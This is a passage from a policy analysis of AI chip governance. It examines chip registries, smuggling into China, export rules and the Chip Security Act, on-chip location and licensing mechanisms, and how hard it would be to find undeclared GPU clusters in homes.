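Under the draft, a broken chip would count as a working one until officials had overseen its destruction and issued a certificate. Governments might also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody could repair them in secret. A data-centre operator could follow this procedure, but few people would arrange for officials to oversee the destruction of a broken graphics card. A registry of consumer GPUs would come to list many cards that no longer existed, and officials could not tell a discarded card from a hidden one.

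### Smuggling as a test

The best evidence of how chips go missing from records comes from smuggling into China. Grunewald and Fist estimate that 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. These chips would have supplied 1 to 40 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired that year (median 10 per cent) and 1 to 30 per cent of its inference capacity (median 6 per cent).

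They simulated two smuggling routes many times with uncertain inputs, then combined the results according to how likely each route was. In one, between 38 and 150 sellers each move between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the other, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy large quantities and pass some of them on. The geometric middle of the ranges for the first route gives:

√(38 × 150) × √(17 × 1,000) × 12 ≈ 118,000 chips a year

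This is close to the published median, but it depends heavily on how many chips each seller is assumed to sell. Sellers in press reports averaged only about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, the 75 or so sellers would move about 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist assume more because several reported orders ran to thousands of chips and the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice, but they concede that the press is more likely to hear about large orders.

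Online listings provide a separate check. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned servers and cards, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy, and some of the listings were probably fake. The evidence is enough to show that a large trade existed, but a state that cannot tell whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips have crossed a border cannot know where each one is.

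A correct location record can still mislead. In one reported case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The chips went to a Malaysian data centre and some weeks later to China. An inspector who visited in those weeks would have found every chip at its recorded location. In another case, Singapore authorities arrested three people in 2025 on suspicion of misstating the destination of servers worth $390 million.

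These cases are evidence against relying on exporters to check their customers, but they don't show that a registry would fail, because none existed when the chips went missing. Grunewald and Fist propose a partial registry, in which anyone who moved more than 100 controlled chips to a foreign place or owner would have to notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within a month. They believe BIS could introduce this under its existing powers. The registry would not cover private buyers, and it would need staff to follow up the reports. In 2024, BIS had about $55 million for enforcement and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Smugglers could probably spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the AI chip controls.

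The best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one that companies could legally export to China, so smugglers stood to make a lot of money. By contrast, people who may lawfully keep a graphics card at home have little reason to lie about it, but also little reason to register it. A domestic registry would therefore probably lose track of more cards because owners neglected to report them than because they lied.

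### The customer checks of January 2026

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that hardly anybody noticed the January 2026 controls, and that they are stricter than some of the controls in Plan A. His list of the January controls is broadly accurate, but it reads as though they cover all sales of AI chips.

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), confirms that they apply only to exports to China and Macau. Before 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips there. It now considers applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. To qualify, an exporter must certify several things:

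- The recipient checks its customers' identities, so that barred users such as foreign armed forces can't use the chips remotely.
- The exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to any of seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
- The recipient keeps the chips physically secure.
- The computing power shipped to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received from the same product.
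- An independent American laboratory will check each shipment before it leaves.

Alexander writes that the laboratory must receive all the chips, but the rule lets it test a representative sample.

The rule does not apply to private buyers in the United States. Someone who buys an H200 in Texas and takes it home faces no identity check under it, and the government does not record the purchase. An individual in China would probably not qualify as a recipient, because the conditions are written for organisations with a secure site and their own screening procedures.

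The rule also creates very few records. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s under the policy. If they did so in one year, applications would cover about 10,000 chips each on average. Tang and Tran also doubt that American officials could check compliance with the licence conditions once the chips were in China, where owners can redirect them and civilian and military users are hard to tell apart.

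The rule came with a tariff increase on chips of the same performance, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The House of Representatives has since passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export law to foreigners who rent American chips over the internet. It would add checks on cloud customers but not on people who own their hardware.

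### Chips already sold

A registry that began with new chips would miss those already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that this gap would still matter as production grows, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Others argue that it wouldn't matter for long, because new chips will soon outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues also reject a voluntary scheme, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding chips back.

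The draft would first require anyone with a cluster above the limit to report it to their own government, which would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors. If a distributor's records showed 40 H100s going to a small company that declared 24, the company would have to explain the other 16, perhaps with a resale receipt that would lead officials to the next owner. Payment records could confirm the sale if either party had lost the paperwork.

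Interviews with the electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers who work on data centres would help where records were incomplete, because these people remember sites that nobody declared. Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips or store them in a monitored building. Scher and colleagues rate how much each method would help domestic authorities find clusters of different sizes, based on their own judgement.

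| Size in H100-equivalents | Target for registering | Declaration | Sales records | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | Never | No rating | No rating | No rating |

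The last row covers nearly everyone who runs AI at home, and the same methods would work poorly for them. People don't hire cooling engineers to install a graphics card. Shops may have deleted old sales records or never taken customers' names. American export rules set a five-year period for keeping records. Even if every shop had kept its receipts that long, those for RTX 2080 Ti cards sold in 2018 would be gone, though people still trade the cards.

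The second-hand market makes old sales records less useful every year, because the first buyer may have sold the card long ago. Better hardware is also about to reach this market. Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring H200s, some of which could end up with private buyers. Online marketplaces would be the most practical place to record resales, since they usually hold account details for both buyer and seller, but private sales between acquaintances would still leave no record. The search by Grunewald and Fist suggests that officials could also monitor public listings quite cheaply, though a listing rarely proves that the seller has the goods.

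### How many records a registry would hold

Registries of AI chips and of consumer GPUs would differ less in size than in the number of people they had to deal with. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 come to about 3.2 million a year. If TPUs make up a third of the world's AI chips, makers ship roughly 10 million AI chips a year. For consumer GPUs, a round figure of 30 million desktop graphics cards a year is a reasonable guess. Both totals are rough assumptions that serve only to show the scale. The number of current entries would be:

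entries = chips shipped a year × years in use

| | AI chips | Consumer GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped each year | 10 million | 30 million |
| Years in use | 5 | 8 |
| Entries in the registry | 50 million | 240 million |
| Holders | 5,000 | About 240 million |
| Entries per holder | 10,000 | 1 |

A database of 240 million entries is technically manageable, since banks and telephone companies run databases of similar size. Checking the entries is much harder. If inspectors visited 1 per cent of holders each year, they would make 50 visits for AI chips and 2.4 million for consumer GPUs. Each visit to a large buyer would also verify thousands of entries, while a visit to a home would verify one.

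The entries for consumer GPUs would also go out of date. Suppose that one card in ten changes hands each year and that owners report only half of these sales. Then 5 per cent of the entries become wrong every year:

share of entries still correct after n years = 0.95ⁿ

The registry would list the correct owner for 77 per cent of five-year-old cards and 66 per cent of eight-year-old cards. In total, about 43 million entries would name the wrong owner. Different assumptions would change that total, but any registry that relies on private sellers to report will become less accurate as its cards age. Large buyers also sell chips, but they sell in batches and under contract, and their accountants need to know what the company owns.

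Recording only the most powerful cards would make the registry smaller. If one card in twenty qualified, the registry would have 12 million entries, fewer than the registry of AI chips, but those cards could still have up to 12 million different holders.

Chips that report their own location could keep tracking records current without relying on owners, but cards already in people's homes weren't designed to do this.

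### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander defends Plan A's registration rules by comparing them with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. By his account, factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also prove that their stock is secure. Pharmacies record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors across the state can consult.

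He argues that this has not produced a surveillance state, and that a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. Doctors and patients bear the burden of forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories, because they are fewer and belong to bigger companies. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying their regulations are, to about the 95th.

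The comparison works reasonably well for the companies Plan A is mainly about. A chip factory, like a drug factory, has one known address and a product that officials can count, and a cloud company that buys 50,000 chips can keep an inventory as a pharmacy does. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because an inspector can return to a data centre and find the same serial numbers, while nobody can check a pill after a patient swallows it.

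The comparison with medicine tracking fails when the buyer is a private person. Patients use up their medicine and have to return for more, so each new prescription updates the record. Someone who buys a graphics card may not go back to the shop for eight years. Patients also may not sell their pills, so the medicine system has no lawful resales to follow, whereas people often sell used graphics cards. A state could ban private sales of cards or require them to go through licensed dealers, but either rule would be much more intrusive than the factory registration Alexander defends.

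Chips also differ from medicines in how much untracked stock already exists. A government that tightens the rules on a medicine can expect most of the old supply to run out or expire within a few years. But hundreds of millions of graphics cards are already in private hands, many without any record of the current owner. A drug registry also relies on doctors to decide whether each patient has a good reason to receive the medicine. Nobody makes that judgment when a shop sells a gaming card, and a card bought for games can run an AI model the same day.

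## Limits built into the chip

Engineers have proposed chips that give evidence of their location, chips that need a permit to run, and chips that work at full speed only in small groups. Of these, only location checks exist in products, and only for data-centre hardware. No state appears to require any of these limits in consumer GPUs.

### Location verification by timed signals

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular version, which relies on landmark servers, trusted computers at known addresses. A check would go roughly as follows:

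1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, which identifies the chip.
4. The server measures the delay and calculates how far away the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to travel there and back, so:

greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

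If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server there within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in optical fibre. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in empty space, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres and still excludes Shenzhen.

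A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can delay a signal even from a nearby chip. Even a fast reply doesn't show who is using the chip or for what, and the method fails if the key leaves the chip.

The checks are cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is under 2 per cent of BIS's enforcement budget for 2024. The H100 already contains the secure area that a check needs, and Transformer reported a successful demonstration on H100s in 2025.

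Nvidia now sells hardware with a related tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates a GPU's location from network delays and readings from the chip, and customers install it themselves. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 1 per cent of a year's AI chip production if makers ship roughly 10 million a year. The requirement is Nvidia's condition for its customers rather than a law. A smuggler would have no reason to install the software, though a missing report could prompt Nvidia to ask the buyer where the chips had gone.

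Timing a chip's replies is poorly suited to locating hardware in homes. A household connection can add several milliseconds before the signal leaves the neighbourhood, so timing might place a graphics card in a country but not in a particular house. The internet address it replied from would reveal more. A downloaded model also runs offline, and an offline card sends no reply, so it cannot be distinguished from one that is switched off.

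### Offline licensing

Offline licensing makes a chip depend on a permit with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The most detailed circuit design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* comes from an engineer named Petrie. A scheme built on it would work roughly like this:

1. The factory fixes the regulator's public key permanently into the chip.
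2. The chip generates a random number from electrical noise, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a permit containing that number and an allowance of computing. The number stops anyone from reusing an old permit.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until its owner gets another permit.

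The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection because its owner can deliver the permit separately. A permit that let an H100 work for 30 days at 30 per cent of its peak speed would cover:

0.3 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

One chip would need 13 of these permits to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. Sixteen chips would reach it in a little over three weeks. The regulator would know how much computing it had allowed but not whether the owner had spent a month training a model or answering questions with a finished one.

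The circuits would take up little space. Each of Petrie's security blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Most of the burden would fall on owners, whose cards would stop working if their permits didn't arrive. If 240 million consumer GPUs each needed a monthly permit and one in 10,000 permits failed to arrive, 24,000 cards would stop every month.

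A version described by the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed instead of stopping it. An H100 would keep about 10 trillion FLOP/s, a twentieth of what each RTX 5090 sustained in the Puro project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which lets customers unlock extra processor features. But those customers have reason to cooperate because they want the features.

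### Limits on linked chips

Limits on the speed of links between chips would let small groups of chips work normally but make large clusters slow. In one proposal, by Kulp and colleagues, a chip would exchange data at full speed only with an approved set of other chips. Each chip would need to check the identity of any chip it connected to and slow the connection if that chip was outside the set. BIS has asked for comments on a similar idea, which would restrict connections outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Such limits would give a regulator no evidence about what anyone was doing. They would also burden honest operators, who might need new approval whenever they replaced a failed chip.

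The proposed speed limit now looks too high. A full set of 8-bit gradients for a 10-billion-parameter model takes 10 seconds to cross a 1-gigabyte-per-second link, compared with 22 minutes over a typical home upload. Developers have already trained models of that size over the internet, using computers on different continents. For a trillion-parameter model, the exchange would take nearly 17 minutes, so the limit might still force a frontier developer to use low-communication methods and lose some efficiency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of a speed that would prevent frontier training but allow legitimate scientific computing.

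Limiting which chips can connect to each other would hardly affect a private owner. Nvidia's recent gaming cards lack its fast chip-to-chip link and exchange data through the computer's motherboard, and a home machine with four cards would fit within any plausible approved group. Running a model on one card requires no link to other cards.

### How far development has got

| Mechanism | Parts already in products | What is missing |
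|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Keys and signed replies in the H100; Nvidia's tracking software | Hardware versions that resist serious tampering |
| Offline licensing | Signed firmware and permanent keys in the H100 | A working prototype of a chip that stops without a government permit |
| Link limits | Fast links within groups of chips | Chips that enforce a limit outside an approved group |

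In 2024, Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Counting from the start of 2024, that meant sometime between mid-2029 and 2032.

Location checks have moved faster than licensing because software can use keys that are already in the chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed licensing as needing research and rated chip-level link limits as speculative. If firms began serious work on licensing in 2027, the 2024 estimate would put widespread use between mid-2032 and 2035.

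### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already contained the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

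According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed approved it on 3 December. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed little. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, covers certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, when companies send them abroad or move them within a foreign country. It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres and does not apply inside the United States. Someone who keeps an RTX 5090 or even an H100 at home in Ohio would have no new duties.

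The Commerce Department could accept regular audits, statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, or timed signals to a landmark server, so companies would not necessarily have to track chips electronically. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or any physical change to a chip for location checks. It would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would be a partial registry of chips abroad.

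Most of the Chip Security Act's requirements would start within a year of enactment. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She says she has no legal background, but her objection to "periodic" audits is sound, because an operator who can predict an inspection has time to move the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column against the bill. Nvidia's decision to require its own location tool weakens that objection for data centres with cooperative operators, but it doesn't show that the tool would catch a determined smuggler.

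Nvidia has consistently opposed controls that can disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 its security chief wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips have no such controls and shouldn't have them, and that the company favoured optional software that the user controls. By November 2026 Nvidia was requiring some customers to use tracking software, but still without a kill switch.

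In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the chip had one. The dispute suggests that a publicly announced control might also drive away Chinese buyers, who have alternatives. Townhall says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

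### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest real trial of a built-in limit on home cards was Nvidia's attempt to slow cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, miners were buying large numbers of gaming cards to earn Ethereum, a digital currency that then rewarded people for doing calculations, and gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded in February with the RTX 3060, whose driver software detected the pattern of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. The driver, the processor and the card's firmware checked one another to prevent owners from removing the limit. Games ran at full speed, and Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors.

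Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit. The company extended the limit to other newly made cards in May 2021 but did not apply it to cards it had already sold. Miners gradually recovered some of the speed, and in May 2022, about 15 months after the limit was introduced, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

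Mining was probably easier to restrict than AI, because Nvidia had to recognise just one well-known calculation that most gamers never performed. AI models use the same kind of arithmetic as many ordinary programs, including games that use small neural networks to sharpen images and photo editors that remove backgrounds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud data centres. An equally accurate limiter on a home card would still misclassify one job in 20, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work. Plan A's idea of redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI would also require distinguishing AI from ordinary programs.

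The trial is weaker evidence against permits that limit total computing, because they don't depend on detecting what a card is doing. But they would restrict games along with AI. Nvidia's limit was also a commercial measure with no legal penalty behind it, and a state could demand a stronger design. Even a 15-month delay could be valuable if defenders needed the time. The trial still shows that once one capable group has defeated a limit, thousands of owners can do the same by downloading the result.

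### Why a chip at home is harder to secure

Tamper resistance is a device's ability to withstand attempts to open, alter or interfere with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that controls on AI chips don't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find. International nuclear inspectors work on a similar basis. This standard suits data centres, where inspectors can return to a known building and check whether the chips have changed since their last visit. Evidence of tampering is nearly useless for chips kept in homes, because inspectors could visit very few owners.

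The owner of a home card can also tamper with it in private for years. To resist tampering, Petrie's design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker has to defeat many of them, but the blocks have no sealed enclosure. Another design, FlexHEG, puts one guard processor in a sealed enclosure that erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip if somebody breaks in. A single enclosure is easier to protect but is also a single point of failure. A clumsy repair or an attempt to add memory at home might destroy an expensive card, and its owner would have to convince the manufacturer that it was an accident.

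The record of existing security hardware is not encouraging. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, and have found flaws in the protected areas of phones and other small devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that protection that works in a data centre may not work elsewhere. A maker also can't repair a chip's permanent circuits with a software update, so they have to withstand attack methods discovered after the chip is made.

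Most built-in limits would apply only to future chips. Location software is a partial exception because it can use keys in chips already sold. If every new consumer GPU had a permit system from the start of 2032 and cards stayed in use for eight years, half of the cards in use at the start of 2036 would still have no limit. The last unrestricted cards would remain in use until 2040. In practice it would take longer, since people would have a reason to repair old cards. Buyers could also turn to foreign cards if their manufacturers left the limits out. Similarly, Townhall reports that foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts after the United States restricted satellite exports in 1998.

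### The security risk to other owners

Nvidia mainly objects that a built-in control endangers everyone who owns the chip, including people with no interest in AI. Its GPUs are inside medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Someone who stole the key to a remote off-switch, or found a flaw in the switch, could disable all of these at once. Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device whose keys the government could access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

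The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip was meant to give the government access to private messages, whereas a permit system need not monitor what a chip's owner does. Nvidia also puts permanent keys in the H100 and requires signed firmware, so owners already depend on a few closely guarded secrets. The FlexHEG designers recommend open-source security circuits that outsiders can examine, and suggest requiring a majority of several governments to approve certain operations. That would make it harder for a single government or thief to switch chips off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, however, that nobody has designed such a shared system in detail.

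These replies don't remove the risk of failure. If a permit system fails, a hospital scanner could stop working without any attack. A state could exempt medical equipment, but the exempt processors would then attract anyone who wanted an unrestricted chip. The objection is strong for consumer GPUs, because a permit system would expose hundreds of millions of owners to this risk while older cards could still run downloaded models.

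Location checks carry much less risk, since an attacker who abused one might learn or fake a chip's location but could not switch the chip off. The risk rises if a state combines the check with region locking, which Brass and Aarne describe as disabling a chip whose location nobody can verify. An internet outage could then disable the chip, as an expired permit would.

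## Finding undeclared machines

A state that required people to declare their AI hardware would also need a way to find undeclared machines. Where sales records did not reveal a machine, officials would have to rely on outward signs that it was running, such as its electricity use, or on people who knew about it. No state appears to search homes for AI hardware. Several do search for cryptocurrency miners, who also run computers at home that use a lot of electricity, and the results of those searches are the best evidence of what a search for AI hardware could achieve.

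### How size affects the search

The commentary on If Anyone Builds It gives MIRI's view of how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find because they are huge, draw a great deal of power and often appear in public reports. Sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find too. At 1,000 chips the answer is unclear, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. These are judgements, and the commentary cites no trial to support them.

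In Appendix D of MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues turn this scale into a search plan, which no state has adopted. Each government would find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its own territory, including those of small organisations and individuals. Other governments would then check that it had not overlooked or hidden any. At every size, much of the search would rely on declarations, sales records and interviews. The table gives the appendix's ratings of three other methods for a government searching its own country, and the power that the chips alone would draw at 700 watts each.

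| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | MIRI's view of the search | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Sting operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easy | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably fairly easy | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No rating |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Unclear | Somewhat useful | No rating | No rating |
| 100 | 70 kW | Quite difficult below this size | No rating | No rating | Very useful |
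| 16 | 11.2 kW | Challenging | No rating | No rating | Very useful |

Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its substation, cooling equipment and heat, but a building that houses a small cluster looks like any other from above. To find small clusters, Scher and colleagues propose using undercover officers who pose as buyers or sellers of chips, and investigators who monitor smugglers and the black market. They also propose adding location tracking to updates to firmware, the software stored on the chip. Owners could decline the updates, so they would bundle the tracking with security fixes that most people want.

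The search would start with the largest data centres because they hold most of the world's AI chips. On the first day, officials would go there to stop anyone removing chips, and would use aircraft to watch for suspicious movements. By day 10, inspectors would be visiting sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case somebody had converted one into a data centre. By day 100, officials would be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into secure buildings.

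Foreign inspectors would play little part in finding the smallest clusters. The draft lets governments request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But it allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country, and the United States and China would both have to approve each one. Domestic police would have to carry out any home searches.

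### Electricity use

Every working chip uses electricity, and the household meter records it. Smart meters usually send a reading every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM* (2026), a paper on detecting electricity theft. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and an RTX 5090 up to 575, so the largest private clusters within MIRI's limit would draw:

16 H100s × 700 W = 11.2 kW

48 RTX 5090s × 575 W = 27.6 kW

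Cooling and the rest of the computer would add to both figures. Scher and colleagues compare 700 watts to the average American home's power use, but a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year averages about 1,200 watts. The table compares typical loads, assuming the chips run day and night.

| Load | Power | Energy in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average American home | 1.2 kW | 860 kWh |
| Four RTX 5090s | 2.3 kW | 1,700 kWh |
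| Electric-car charger | 7 to 11.5 kW while charging | About 300 kWh |
| 16 H100s | 11.2 kW | 8,100 kWh |
| British household supply (100 amps) | 23 kW at most | 16,600 kWh at most |
| 48 RTX 5090s | 27.6 kW | 19,900 kWh |
| American household supply (200 amps) | 48 kW at most | 34,600 kWh at most |

At any one moment, 16 H100s draw about as much power as a car on a fast home charger. But the car stops charging after a few hours, so chips in constant use would take about 27 times as much energy over a month. Officials would therefore learn much more from a month's total than from one evening's readings. Electric heating is harder to rule out because it can run for most of a cold day. Heated pools, pottery kilns and home workshops can also push a household's electricity use far above the average.

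The 48 gaming cards would need more power than a standard British supply can deliver. Their owner would have to ask the network company for a larger connection, which would leave a record. A 200-amp American supply could power them. A typical hobbyist would be much less conspicuous, since four RTX 5090s running four hours a day use about 280 kWh a month, slightly less than the car.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use. They warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The estimate is also unreliable for a house. By MIRI's assumptions, training with 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s would take about 2,000 kWh, which an average American home uses in a little over two months. At the speed of the Puro project's gaming cards, the same energy would yield only a quarter of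 the computing. An official who didn't know which chips were in the house could therefore be wrong by a factor of four, and would also have to subtract the household's other electricity use.

Research on meter data has concentrated on electricity theft. *EnThM* compares each new reading with the customer's running average to look for statistically unlikely patterns, and its method was highly accurate on benchmark data. Other researchers have long tried to pick out individual appliances from a household's total load, which is easier when an appliance has a distinctive pattern. No published study appears to identify AI work, or even mining, from ordinary household readings. Scher and Thiergart think that even in a known data centre, it would be difficult to classify a chip's activity from its power use if the operator wanted to mislead inspectors.

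### Heat and noise

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Sixteen H100s would give off as much as seven or eight portable heaters, and their owner would have to get that heat out of the building. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, and at close range it may also help with smaller sites. Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials use drones and handheld thermal devices at suspected cryptocurrency-mining premises. But four gaming cards produce no more heat than an ordinary fan heater.

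A thermal image also doesn't show what is producing the heat. In 2021, police in the West Midlands of England used a drone to find a suspiciously warm industrial unit, raided it expecting a cannabis farm and found about 100 bitcoin miners. Bakeries, saunas and badly insulated houses can look much the same in a thermal image. Whether police may use thermal cameras on a home without a warrant is a separate legal question.

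Noise is an even weaker signal. Servers and mining machines have small, fast fans that neighbours may hear through a wall, but air conditioners and pool pumps sound similar, and a well-built gaming computer is fairly quiet. *Malaysia Loses Over RM4.57 Billion (US$1.1 Billion) To Illegal Crypto Mining Operations*, from the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, mentions soundproofing and heavy ventilation in miners' premises. No government appears to search by measuring noise, so it matters mainly when it leads someone to complain.

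### Purchases and internet traffic

Buying a single graphics card in a shop is ordinary, but purchase records become useful when one buyer acquires far more hardware than a household needs. Wasil and colleagues propose watching customs data for sudden surges in imports of powerful GPUs, and requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Even at the launch price of $1,999 each, 48 RTX 5090s would cost about $96,000, which would stand out on a private account. But an internet café with 48 gaming computers would buy the same cards, and on a busy evening it might use nearly as much power as an AI system built from them. Film studios, architects and universities also buy graphics cards in bulk.

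Monitoring internet traffic is of little use for finding a person who runs a finished model, because the machine needs no connection once the model is on its disk. The download may be large, and an internet provider could usually see which site it came from. A compressed copy of DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up about 336 gigabytes, as much as two or three big video games. But Scher and colleagues note that Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, so a list of its visitors would consist largely of students, programmers and curious people. Pooled training produces more traffic, though Rahman doubts that monitoring would distinguish it from normal household use.

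### Tips from neighbours and insiders

A tip can reveal a machine of any size if someone other than its owner knows about it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers "somewhat useful" to domestic authorities at every size from 16 H100-equivalents up. Their draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and relatives who report hidden chips, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Wasil and colleagues propose paying informants as well, citing the American Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customer funds, and in 2018 three people who had exposed the misuse received $83 million between them.

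Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A large data centre needs hundreds of workers. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) describes a much smaller operation, which still had a manager, two technicians and four rented buildings. Someone with a few graphics cards in a spare room may have no accomplices who could report them.

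Neighbours are a broader source of information. Malaysian ministers ask the public to report suspicious electricity use, and Iran's state power company has offered rewards for reports of unlicensed miners. Such reports cost the state little, but neighbours can easily mistake a noisy air conditioner for a server, and some will report people they dislike.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a test that rarely makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. Suppose a country has 10 million homes, 1,000 of which contain an undeclared cluster, and a test of meter data catches 95 per cent of the clusters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other homes. The test would flag 950 homes that have a cluster and about 100,000 that don't.

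true alarms = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

false alarms = 0.01 × 9,999,000 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flagged home in 106 would contain a cluster. If each team of inspectors visited two homes a day, 220 days a year, checking every flagged home would take 229 teams a year. A test that caught every cluster would add only 50 true alarms, so the state would do better to flag fewer innocent homes. For half of all alarms to be true, the test could wrongly flag no more than one home in about 10,500.

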